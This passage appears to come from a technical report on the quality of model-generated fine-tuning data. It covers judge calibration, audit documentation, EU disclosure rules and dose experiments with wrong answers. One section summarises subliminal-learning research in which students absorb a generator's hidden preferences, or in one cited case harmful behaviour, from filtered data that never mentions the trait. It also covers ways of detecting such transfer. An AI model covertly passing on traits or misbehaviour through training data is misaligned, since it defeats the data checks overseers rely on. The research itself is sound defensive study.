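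A judge's error rates measured on one generator's output may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler found that a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a *J* of 0.18 on Gemma 3's biology answers but 0.53 on those of Qwen 2.5 7B. On math questions the values were close, at 0.64 and 0.67. In one subject, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

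When errors are rare, a small change in a judge's accuracy can have a large effect on the corrected error rate. If the judge in the example had a specificity of 0.90 on a new batch instead of 0.95, false alarms would account for the whole flagged 10%, and the corrected error rate would be zero. A developer who changes the generator, the prompt or the type of document should therefore measure the judge's accuracy again.

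The calibration set must also use the same unit as the count, whether claims or question-answer pairs. A judge's sensitivity measured on individual false claims does not apply to a count of flagged pairs, because the judge has several chances to flag an answer that contains several false claims.

### An audit by a judge and a person

In *Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model and human reviewers audited the same kind of accepted data. The dataset, PersonaKnob, has 1,551 examples for training a model's manner, rather than question-answer pairs from documents. Each example has a scenario with a question, a good reference answer, and other answers that are each written to fail in one respect, such as empathy or resistance to flattery. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the material. GPT-4.1-nano filtered it, and then four graduate students reviewed 1,700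 examples and passed 91.2% of them.

For the audit, another graduate student and GLM-5-Turbo, a model not otherwise used in the project, scored accepted examples on nine yes-or-no criteria, three for each type of fault. An example counted as having a fault if it failed any of the three criteria for it.

| Fault in an accepted example | Judge model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic or contradictory scenario | 5.6% | 2.4% |
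| Reference answer that distorts the scenario | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| Deliberately flawed answer that is useless for comparison | 8.8% | 4.9% |

The judge reported a higher fault rate than the person on all nine criteria. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge was oversensitive and that the human rates are more reliable. They may be right, but a person who overlooked faults would produce the same pattern. Telling the two explanations apart would require reviewing the examples on which the judge and the person disagreed, and the paper reports no such review. It also reports no agreement statistic, so the two may have flagged mostly different examples.

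The person's three rates add up to 10.8%, which Wang and colleagues give as the upper bound on examples with any fault. The judge's rates add up to 21.8%. Neither total allows for sampling error, and the paper does not give the sample size. Rates of 0.7% and 0.8% cannot both occur in a small sample, so the person probably read more than 500 examples. If the sample had 600 examples, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.5% rate of distorted reference answers would be 2.3% to 5.3%. The paper is also unclear about how the team chose the examples, since the main text calls the samples "curated" and the appendix calls them random.

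### What the documentation should record

A second team can repeat an audit only if the first team records how it drew the sample and what it counted as an error. The entries below are for an invented dataset and use the 400-pair audit described above.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Pairs before and after each check | 10,000 generated; 8,160 accepted by the judge |
| How the sample was drawn | 400 accepted pairs, at most one per passage, with the random seed and pair identifiers |
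| Groups and their weights | 90% leaflets, 10% tables |
| Unit and definition of error | The pair; full written guidelines attached |
| Annotators' separate labels | 14 and 12 marked wrong, 8 in common; kappa 0.60 |
| Final count and interval | 12 errors; 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Judge | Exact model version, prompt and settings |
| Calibration counts | 80 of 100 bad pairs flagged; 95 of 100 good pairs accepted |

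The calibration counts are more useful than the two rates alone, because a reader needs them to calculate an interval. Publishing the source passages and a sample of the rejected pairs would also let others check how many good pairs the judge rejected. If the passages are confidential, the developer can give an outside auditor access.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, including generated data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. Providers must name the general-purpose models that generated their synthetic data if those models have been on the market, and describe any other generators, including their own unreleased models.

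These requirements cover much less than an audit record would. A provider could write "GPT-4" without giving the version. The notice does not require the exact mix of data sources, and its requirements for synthetic data do not include prompts, checks or error rates. A summary could therefore meet the rules without showing whether 1% or 20% of the generated answers were wrong.

The duty applies to model providers, so someone who only publishes a dataset does not have to file a summary. A developer who fine-tunes another company's model has to file one only if the modification makes that developer the provider of the resulting model. Separate guidelines define when this happens. The summary then covers only the data used for the modification.

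According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Models on the market before the duty took effect have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five published summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from the major providers, although many of them had released updated models since the template came out.

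## Do fine-tuned models repeat the generator's errors?

Fine-tuning doesn't test whether an answer is true. For each question-answer pair, the training program calculates a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student model assigns to the stored answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Suppose the stored answer to "Which country is Kilimanjaro in?" is "Kenya", which is wrong, and the student at first assigns it a probability of 5%. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 3.0. Once training has raised the probability to 90%, the loss is 0.1. The calculation would be the same if the stored answer were the correct one, "Tanzania".

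*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) splits the average loss over a dataset into two parts. One depends only on how varied the generator's answers are, so training cannot change it. The other measures how far the student's probabilities are from the generator's, and it is zero only when they match. A student therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing the generator exactly, including its errors. Real students fall well short of an exact match, but training moves them toward it. Quality checks are worth running because, if a developer has filtered the pairs, training moves the student toward the filtered answers instead.

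A student model that sees the passage can also learn to contradict it from training answers that contradict their own passages, such as the one that dates the first ascent of Kilimanjaro to 1887. This may do little damage if thousands of other answers agree with their passages.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a dataset has three separately generated answers for each fact, and 20% of the answers are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. The chance that a majority give the same false answer is at most 10.4%, because wrong answers may differ. With nine answers per fact, this upper limit drops to 2.0%.

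A systematic error appears in all three answers, or in all nine. GPT-4's false statement about Peru's last World Cup is systematic because the method called for ten question-answer pairs based on it.

This reasoning treats training as a vote, which is only roughly right. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested it on small models trained from scratch on mathematics. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give 50% of the probability to the correct solution and split the other 50% among all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced.

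When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When every error of a given type followed the same false rule, the figure fell to 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were shorter. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same pattern, giving the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the time with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with consistent ones. The preference for correct solutions was modest even with random errors, and three models smaller than 86 million parameters showed none on this dataset. The correct answer was favored over one false rule of a different design, so consistency may not be the only factor.

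Random errors also do less damage than consistent ones because they are spread over many wrong answers. If half of the training answers are correct and the rest are scattered over a dozen wrong values, the correct answer is still the most likely one. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most likely next token. They solved 52.8% of the problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with errors that followed a consistent rule. These models were trained from scratch on arithmetic and algebra, so the percentages do not carry over to a large model fine-tuned on leaflets. But the difference between random and consistent errors is relevant to any dataset with repeated mistakes.

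Systematic errors also make up a larger share of all errors as generators improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

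Sampling several answers and looking for disagreement did not detect self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a detector of this type scored 0.88 on errors that varied but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Models from different families shared fewer errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama was the larger model, so part of the difference may be that it knew more. Even so, a developer can expose many systematic errors by having models from two families answer each question and checking where they disagree. This check would still miss errors in the source passage. Tan and colleagues also tested models answering from memory, and two models reading the same confusing sentence may agree on a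 wrong answer more often.

### A student that learned Gemini's mistakes

The most direct evidence about a fine-tuned student model comes from a project on study-abroad advice. In the fourth version of *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Md Millat Hosen withdrew two claims about the training method and added an unfavorable evaluation of the resulting model.

Hosen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,274 conversations written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The training made three passes over the data and used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A program created the questions by filling templates with random countries, degrees and sources of funding, and Gemini answered them without any documents. Some combinations made no sense, such as a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical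 School, which has no such program.

Automatic checks found no formatting faults and no duplicate conversations. None of them checked facts.

Hosen then gave 50 held-out prompts to the student and to the original Mistral model. A Claude model scored both sets of answers without being told which model had written them.

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to Gemini's answers (BERTScore) | 0.098 | 0.161 |
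| Overlap in wording with Gemini's answers (ROUGE-L) | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| Judge's score for accuracy, out of 3 | 2.14 | 1.74 |
| Judge's score for helpfulness, out of 3 | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| Prompts on which the judge preferred it | 46% | 18% |

The remaining 36% were ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 23 prompts to 9 would occur about 2% of the time. The original model declined or hedged on only two prompts and the fine-tuned model on one, so the original model did not win by refusing to answer.

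The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, and it scored the original higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive cases against government, university and scholarship pages and found four in which only the fine-tuned model made a confident factual error. He then looked for similar errors in the training conversations.

| Topic | Fine-tuned model's error | Related error in the training data |
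|---|---|---|
| Health cover in Australia | International students can join Medicare, the public health system, after at least six months | They may be able to join after more than 12 months |
| Medical degrees | Admission steps for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford, which does not exist | Entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford, a label made up by the template |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Named scholarships with no evidence that they exist | Commonwealth Scholarships for Brazil, which is not in the Commonwealth |
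| Harvard Medical School | All applicants must submit scores from the GRE, a general graduate admissions test | Invented requirements for the nonexistent data science degree |

The Medicare error is the most convincing match. International students generally cannot join Medicare, and their visas require them to hold private cover. The student model repeated the training answer's false claim that there is a waiting period but gave a different period, so a search for copied sentences would have missed the error. The Harvard match is much weaker, because inventing requirements for an imaginary degree is only broadly similar to misstating the test for a real one.

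The judge found clear errors in 11 of the 40 sampled training answers (28%). Including less certain errors, such as a wrong accreditation body, raises the count to 16 answers (40%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 55%).

Hosen reasonably concludes that the data was enough to explain the student's errors, but the study cannot rule out that training on confident, detailed answers made the student more likely to invent details in general. Hosen has proposed the right test but not run it. It would compare the two models on prompts whose nearest training answers are correct. If the student does worse only where the training answers are wrong, inheritance is the better explanation.

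The experiment has other serious limits. Hosen trained one student once, and one judge scored each answer once. A judge from the same model family also estimated the error rate in the training data, so a shared bias could affect both results. No human raters checked the judge's verdicts. Gemini 1.0 Pro was a weaker generator than GPT-4, and the questions came from templates instead of documents. The experiment shows that an unchecked dataset can make a model worse, but not how often a student would inherit errors from question-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote about a clean set of leaflets.

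### Why the test set needs different answers

Hosen's similarity scores alone would make the fine-tuned model look better than the original. Gemini generated both the training answers and the test set's reference answers, so the fine-tuned model scored well when its answers resembled Gemini's, even if Gemini's were wrong.

Suppose a generator writes the answer key for a 100-question test and makes systematic errors on 15 of the questions. A fine-tuned model that repeats all of the generator's answers will score 100, while one that answers every question correctly will score 85. A developer who chooses between them by score will therefore choose the less accurate model.

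Random errors are less misleading than systematic ones. If the generator makes different mistakes in the training and test answers, copying the training mistakes does not help on the test, and both student models lose points.

Holding back part of the dataset before training, as Hosen did, prevents a student model from memorizing the test answers, but it does not remove errors that the generator makes in both the training and test data. The tests that Mecklenburg and colleagues had GPT-4 write and grade share this weakness. A test set from another model family is better, but the safest answer key is one that people have checked against sources outside the dataset.

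The developer can also use the corrected answer key to measure inherited errors directly. Suppose reviewers correct 15 of the 100 test answers, and the developer keeps the generator's original wrong answers. The student gives the generator's wrong answer to three of these 15 questions before fine-tuning and to 11 afterwards. This increase is a better measure of copied mistakes than a change in overall accuracy, which could also come from the student forgetting things or learning a new style. With only 15 questions the estimate is rough, so it makes sense to collect more during the ordinary audit.

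Human raters can also be misled if they judge answers without checking facts, which was the main lesson of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). At the time, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its output. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models (1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters) on conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

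The student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on the most data. That student's factual scores fell, however. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
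| About 6,000 short question-answer pairs by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The short pairs imitated the test questions, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in a few words. Some of the loss may come from learning to chat, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between conversations and test questions. They did not test whether the student models repeated ChatGPT's particular mistakes, so the study is better evidence about misleading evaluations than about inherited errors.

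It is still unclear when a stronger model's output helps a student model, but *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found that learning from a stronger model helped most when training data was scarce. Adding noisy generated examples to good data gave only a limited gain, because they diluted the good data. The study proposes training on the generated examples first and finishing on the better data, which would also be a sensible order for a developer with a small set of verified question-answer pairs.

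### When generated pairs reduced hallucinations

Generated data does not always make a model less reliable. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a Samsung television from its manual. The model received the relevant section of the manual with every question, during both training and testing.

Paid annotators wrote the 534 questions in one training set. For the generated sets, the team took the 208 sections of the manual that those questions referred to and had a model write two question-answer pairs about each, giving 416 pairs per set. GPT-4o wrote one set and Llama-3-8B, the same model as the student, wrote the other.

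The team used 50 test questions to measure the share of claims in the student models' answers that the manual supported. Three linguistics students also rated 100 answers, half of them to difficult questions from online forums. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained information not in the manual, and as good if it had no faults or correctly said that the manual lacked the information.

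| Training data | Claims supported by the manual | Hallucinations in 100 answers | Good answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 13 | 75 |
| Human questions, answers corrected by a person | 88.1% | 14 | 69 |
| Human questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% | 13 | 70 |
| Pairs by GPT-4o | 91.2% | 9 | 78 |
| Pairs by Llama-3 | 92.1% | 7 | 82 |
| Pairs by Llama-3, plus 100 refusals | 94.6% | 6 | 91 |

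The generated pairs led to fewer hallucinations than the crowdsourced questions, and the student's own answers were about as useful as GPT-4o's. With only 100 rated answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Only the set with refusals led to significantly more good answers than the original model gave. To make this set, the team took 100 training questions, attached the wrong section of the manual to each, and had Llama-3 write a reply saying that the section did not have the answer.

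The comparison between "human" and "generated" data is also limited because no student was trained on human-written answers. The annotators wrote only questions, and Llama-3 answered them. GPT-4o reviewed both generated sets and rewrote the answers it flagged as faulty. Llama-3 was therefore trained on its own answers after a stronger model had corrected them, and the study does not show what would have happened without those corrections. When Llama-3-70B, instead of GPT-4o, corrected the crowdsourced set's answers, only 82.0% of the resulting student's claims were supported.

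Lewis and colleagues suspect that a student model learns more reliably from text that resembles what it would write itself. To test this, they made two training mixes, each drawn equally from the two generated sets. One contained pairs that Llama-3 found relatively predictable, and the other contained less predictable pairs. On the annotators' 534 questions, which neither student had seen, 91.0% of claims were supported after training on the predictable mix and 88.3% after training on the other, a significant difference. This fits with other evidence that training on facts that are new to the student can increase hallucinations, even when the facts are correct.

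Several things could explain why this project succeeded and Hosen's did not. The television pairs came from a manual, a strong model had corrected them, and the student could consult the manual when it answered. Hosen's student had to rely on memory for rules that Gemini had often got wrong. No experiment has tested these conditions separately, but all of them favored the television project. A few wrong pairs are likely to do less harm when the student has access to the correct answer.

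The studies also measured errors differently. The television study counted a claim as wrong if the manual did not support it, so a claim that repeated a mistake in the manual would have counted as correct. Hosen compared answers with outside sources.

### Traits that pass through clean data

A student can also pick up traits from its generator that the training data never mentions. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another experiment, a student picked up harmful behavior from number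 lists written by a model that the team had trained to behave badly.

Gisler and colleagues used paraphrased sentences instead of number lists, which is closer to how developers make question-answer pairs. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text, telling it to love a particular animal. They then told it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on ordinary subjects faithfully. They used two kinds of filter to remove inaccurate paraphrases and any that contained words related to the animal, then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

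The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points, and the preference for eagles by 11.1, relative to a student trained on paraphrases from a generator with no such instruction. Preferences for elephants and wolves rose by less than 3 points each, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The preference for dolphins rose nearly as much, by 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. An entailment check would have passed these paraphrases, since each one kept the meaning of its source sentence. However, no people checked the paraphrases, so faint traces of the preference may have remained.

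The effect depends heavily on the conditions.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Generator and student share a base model | Transfer through number lists is strongest between copies of the same model and weak between different ones. |
| Training method | Small LoRA add-ons pass on a preference from much less data than full fine-tuning does. |
| Amount of different data | More unique examples strengthen the effect, and repeating the same ones is a poor substitute. |
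| Matching prompts | The trait can largely disappear if the system prompt changes after training. |

Researchers disagreed about the second condition. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest with medium-sized LoRA add-ons and vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced that peak, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, to using the same learning rate for every add-on size. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and small add-ons need a higher one. When each size had a suitable rate, the smallest add-on had the strongest effect.

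When students were trained on 25,800 number lists from a generator with a preference for cats, the one with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the one that was fully fine-tuned. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues have the better case because their result explains the earlier one. Their result also means that testing a dataset with one training method does not show that it is safe with another.

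Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts does not depend on that dispute. In one experiment, a Qwen student trained on number lists from a generator that favored wolves named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A developer who tests a student under a different prompt from the one its users will have could miss the trait.

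Some biases pass between model families. In phantom transfer, the generator answers ordinary requests and filters remove open references to its preference, but the model trained on the answers still picks it up. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in such data, which people and judge models could often identify. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that simple text embeddings could also detect the bias. Better inspection may therefore be enough to catch the problem.

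The risk is limited for most datasets written by GPT-4, because it depends on the generator and student sharing a base model, and the students are usually open models such as Llama or Mistral. The exceptions are models trained on their own output, such as the GPT-4 students of Mecklenburg and colleagues or the Llama-3 student trained on Llama-3's pairs about the television. The subject matter may limit the risk further. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that random numbers and gibberish passed on a bias more effectively than medical text did, and a hospital's leaflets are closer to the medical text.

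These experiments mostly measured simple preferences that the researchers had deliberately installed. They do not show that a student model would pick up a generator's error about Medicare from correct answers on other subjects. The risk from wrong answers in the training data itself is much better established.

A developer with access to the base model's parameters can look for a hidden instruction behind the training data. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that would make the dataset most probable. On number lists from generators with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the right animal. OpenAI never released GPT-4's parameters, so nobody outside the company can run this search on GPT-4.

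The simpler precaution is to avoid giving the generator a personality it does not need. A prompt such as "You are an enthusiastic salesperson for our clinic" may affect more than the tone of the answers, and a student model that shares the generator's base model could pick up the enthusiasm even from question-answer pairs that pass every accuracy check.

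## How many wrong answers can a training set hold?

An audit estimates how many wrong pairs remain in a dataset, but not how much harm they do. Researchers measure that harm with dose experiments. They corrupt a known share of the training answers, fine-tune a student model on the resulting data, and compare it with one trained on clean data. The results vary widely. One student lost more than a third of its score when 30% of the answers in a reading dataset were wrong, while several students learned mathematics almost as well from wrong solutions as from right ones.

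### Random answers in a reading dataset

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used 10,000 training pairs from SQuAD, a reading dataset written by people. The researchers replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers with random answers from other pairs, without changing the passages or questions. In their example, the passage dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and the corrupted answer is "the 10th century". In separate runs, they kept the answers and added typing or grammar errors to the inputs. The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 clean test questions.

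| Training data | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2 (500 million) | Llama-2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.1 | 41.0 | 20.0 |
| Clean | 35.5 | 68.0 | 85.7 |
| 20% random answers | 33.7 | 60.9 | 79.0 |
| 30% random answers | 32.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| 40% random answers | 31.6 | 49.7 | 73.9 |
| Typing errors, 40% level | 44.0 | 69.6 | 83.7 |
| Grammar errors, 40% level | 35.7 | 70.6 | 86.5 |

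Qwen2 lost 7 points with the smallest share of wrong answers and 18 with the largest, but even then it scored higher than before fine-tuning. Llama-2's scores are irregular, since it scored 22 points higher with 40% wrong answers than with 30%. The paper reports no repeat runs for question answering, so the score of 52.2 may come from one failed run.

The researchers did repeat one condition on another task, training Llama-2 to sort reviews into positive and negative with 40% of the labels flipped. Three extra runs, which differed only in their random seed, scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, compared with about 94% for clean labels. Chance variation that large could easily explain the dip at 30%, and 73.9 could also have been a lucky result, so we can't infer a threshold from Llama-2's question-answering scores. Its learning rate for question answering was ten times Qwen2's, which may have made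 its training less stable.

Typing and grammar errors did little harm. They lowered scores by at most about 2 points, and scores were often slightly higher with them. GPT-2's jump to 44.0 is hard to believe, because the same kind of error had slightly lowered its score at the 20% and 30% levels. A developer should therefore correct wrong answers before fixing spelling in the passages, except where a typing error makes a passage false by changing a date or a drug dose.

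It also matters which examples are wrong. On the review task, GPT-2 scored 82.3% when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random, but 75.5% when they flipped the labels of the examples with the most influence on the model. The paper's main results give the lower figure, so its other scores may also overstate the damage from random mistakes.

All these error rates are far above the few percent that a well-checked dataset might have. Linear interpolation between Qwen2's scores on clean data and at 20% errors would predict a loss of about one point at 3%, but the experiment did not test any rate that low.

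### A dose experiment with GPT-4o

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the examples were correct, and the rest were obviously or subtly wrong. The coding sets had only obvious errors. They ran every condition three times. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then leveled off. They recommend at least 50% correct data.

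That threshold is poorly supported. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect data will "dramatically degrade" performance, but the results section describes the effect of the same amounts as insignificant. The point plotted as 100% correct is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by wrong examples from the harm done by fine-tuning itself.

Student models trained on subtle errors usually scored higher than those trained on obvious ones. Subtle errors may do less damage, but a judge model graded the answers, and it may have missed subtle errors in the students' answers too. The study is reasonable evidence that mostly wrong data ruins a model, but it doesn't establish what happens when only 10% of the answers are wrong.

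### When wrong solutions did little harm

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, tested the effect of wrong answers written by GPT-4 itself. GPT-4-1106-preview got 17.5% of 1,000 algebra problems wrong, and 7.9% of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then trained student models on all the solutions, on only the correct ones, or on a full set in which rewritten reference solutions replaced the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems each student solved.

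| Student and test | All solutions | Wrong ones removed | Wrong ones replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, algebra | 30.1 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, algebra | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.8 |

The team repeated the test with solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, for 12 comparisons in all. Removing the wrong solutions lowered the score in eight comparisons and raised it in three. Replacing the wrong solutions raised the score in six and lowered it in six, with an average gain of 0.1 points. With about 1,000 test problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the experiment would have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely at these error rates.

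The choice of generator mattered more than the number of wrong answers. Mistral solved 30.1% of the algebra problems after training on GPT-4's solutions but only 26.5% after training on Claude's, although Claude had made fewer mistakes.

*FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Amazon, also found that wrong solutions did little harm. The team had Qwen2.5-32B write 150,000 mathematics problems and a smaller Qwen model solve each one three times. They applied six filtering strategies, two of which kept every problem, and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on each resulting dataset. They then repeated the comparison with 45,000 problems per strategy, the number that passed the strictest filter. The scores are averages over GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

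| Strategy | Problems kept | Score with all kept problems | Score with 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if all three solutions agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Keep if a model calls the problem solvable; use the best-rated solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Keep if a model calls the problem solvable; use the first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| Keep if at least two solutions agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
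| Keep everything; use the first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Keep everything; use the majority solution, or the first if all differ | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

The student model trained on the most strictly filtered data scored worst, and the best one was trained on a set that kept every problem. When the training sets were the same size, scores differed by less than a point between strategies, so the advantage of the lenient strategies came from keeping more problems.

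The fourth and last rows show how much error the student tolerated. They differ by 60,000 problems on which no two solutions agreed, and adding those problems raised the score by 1.7 points. At most one of three different answers can be correct, so about two-thirds or more of the added solutions were probably wrong. That would be at least 40,000 wrong solutions in a set of 150,000, or 27%. The true figure is uncertain because Seegmiller and colleagues did not measure error rates, and a program may treat two forms of the same answer as different.

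The filter for solvable problems was also unreliable. When the team tried it on MATH's human-written test problems, it rejected 30% of them, mostly from the harder levels.

FLAMES also shows that the quality of solutions can matter. In another comparison, with 50,000 problems, using a weaker model to write the solutions cut the student's score on MATH, the harder test, from 56.4 to 49.3 but raised its GSM8K score from 82.5 to 85.1.

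Other studies trained students on wrong solutions alone. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Qwen3-4B wrote 48,000 solutions, and students trained on the 25,778 wrong ones did nearly as well as those trained on the 22,222 correct ones. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that training on wrong solutions from a much smaller model raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 30.7% to 43.8%.

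*Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. The unfiltered set gave better results on two competition exams (50.0% to 43.3% and 53.3% to 33.3%). Each exam has 30 questions, so the gaps are two and six questions, and the filtered set was less than half as large. The filter had mostly removed long solutions to difficult problems, the same side effect that Seegmiller and colleagues saw.

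### Why the results differ

A wrong mathematics solution can still contain a lot of useful reasoning. If a ten-step solution has a slip in step eight, the first seven steps still show how to set up the problem. A SQuAD answer is only a few words long, so replacing it with a wrong one leaves nothing useful and, worse, trains the student to ignore the passage.

The mathematics students had also learned a lot of mathematics before fine-tuning. Training on long solutions can teach them to work in steps and check their results, even when the solutions are wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong final answers could even be better training data than human-written ones, because they were closer to what the student would write.

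Facts are different because a student model can't use the other training pairs to correct a wrong date. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's answers back to its training data, fine-tuned models on a mixture of true and deliberately false facts. Llama 3.1 8B, which could probably already answer many of the true facts correctly, became no more accurate but gave many more of the false answers. Models with 1 billion parameters learned both the true and the false facts. The more facts a student can already answer correctly, the less it can gain from correct pairs, but wrong pairs can still teach it false answers.

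Wrong answers in training data can harm a student model even when the examples include step-by-step reasoning. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about SQuAD passages, and the examples with correct answers gave the highest accuracy. A wrong answer may come from misreading the passage, and this student needed to learn careful reading.

The kind of error also matters. Krestnikov found that random errors do less damage than consistent ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that Zhu and colleagues found in 2022 that BERT, an older language model, still performed well with artificial label errors but did much worse with realistic ones. The SQuAD experiment may therefore understate the harm from plausible mistakes. But a generator seldom writes anything as useless as "the 10th century" for the Eiffel Tower, and a model can still learn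 something from a partly wrong answer.

### Choosing how strict a filter should be

A stricter filter removes more wrong pairs, but it also removes more good ones, often the hard ones. The earlier example had 10,000 pairs, 1,200 of them bad. Suppose that 2,000 of the 8,800 good pairs are hard. The middle row shows the judge from that example, and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

| Filter | Wrong pairs left | Easy good pairs left | Hard good pairs left | Share wrong | Share hard and good |
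|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 720 | 6,664 | 1,800 | 7.8% | 19.6% |
| Medium | 240 | 6,460 | 1,460 | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| Strict | 60 | 5,440 | 600 | 1.0% | 9.8% |

Moving from the medium filter to the strict one removes 180 wrong pairs and 1,880 good ones, including more than half of the remaining hard pairs. That may be worthwhile for data about a hospital's drug doses, but probably not for teaching a student to reason about ordinary leaflets.

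In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analyze this trade-off mathematically for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Their model first learns its weights from *n* real examples. It then answers new questions, with random noise added to each answer. A verifier keeps only answers within a distance *δ* of the truth, and the model learns from those.

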